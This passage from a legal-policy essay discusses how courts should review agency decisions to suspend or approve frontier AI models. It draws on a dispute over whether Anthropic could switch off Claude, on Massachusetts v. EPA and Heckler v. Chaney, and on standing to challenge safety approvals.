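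A judge reading alone might well have believed Michael's claim that Anthropic could switch off Claude during a battle, and a cleared lawyer might have too. Engineers had to explain that the company had no such access. The government should therefore disclose its technical premise even if it keeps its sources and targets secret. It could also show classified details to a developer's cleared engineers, which would probably have been practical for Anthropic because it already had a Top Secret facility clearance. In the California case, secrecy was no excuse, because the government later filed the entire record in public.

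In a dispute about marginal risk, a judge could appoint an expert with a security clearance to run the government's secret test on the restricted model and on several public ones. Suppose the restricted model finds 30 of 40 hidden flaws and the best public model finds 29. The expert could report those two numbers without revealing the flaws, and the agency would then have to explain why the difference justified a suspension. If the best public model found only five, the developer's argument that attackers already had the same capability would be much weaker.

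### Does a finding of safety deserve the same deference?

An agency can also be wrong when it decides a product is safe enough, or decides not to investigate. In 1999, environmental groups and others asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, saying it lacked the power to regulate them and that doing so would be unwise anyway because of scientific uncertainty, the president's foreign policy and the government's voluntary programmes.

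In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the EPA. The Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate pollutants from cars if, in its judgement, they contributed to air pollution that endangered health or welfare. The agency therefore had to decide whether they did, or give a reason connected to the statute for not deciding. Citing "residual uncertainty" was not enough. If the uncertainty was too great for the EPA to form a reasoned judgement, it had to say so.

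Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, replied that the Act didn't specify when the agency had to make a judgement, so the agency could reasonably delay. His concern is fair for an AI agency with a small staff, which can't investigate every alarming paper. The majority's rule leaves room for such limits, since the majority described review of a refusal to regulate as extremely limited and highly deferential. But under that rule, an agency can't use general uncertainty as an excuse never to decide.

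The case would help little against today's voluntary framework for AI, because no federal statute requires officials to restrict dangerous frontier models. If Congress created such a duty, a state could ask the agency to act, and the agency couldn't refuse merely because it preferred a voluntary accord. But under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts usually won't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action in a particular case, so a law providing only that officials "may" suspend a model would probably give outsiders no way to force a suspension.

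Judges should give findings of safety and danger about the same deference but ask different questions about them. An agency that cites a successful break-in as evidence of danger must explain why the break-in matters outside the laboratory and what the model adds to existing tools, while an agency that cites failed attempts as evidence of safety must explain how hard the testers tried.

In practice, approvals would still get less scrutiny, because a developer that loses sales can easily show a court that a refusal has harmed it, while people who might suffer a cyberattack next year often can't show enough harm to sue over an approval. Massachusetts could sue partly because it was a state losing coastline. Congress could let states and operators of hospitals or power grids challenge an approval. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, they would also need a few days between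 the approval and the release.
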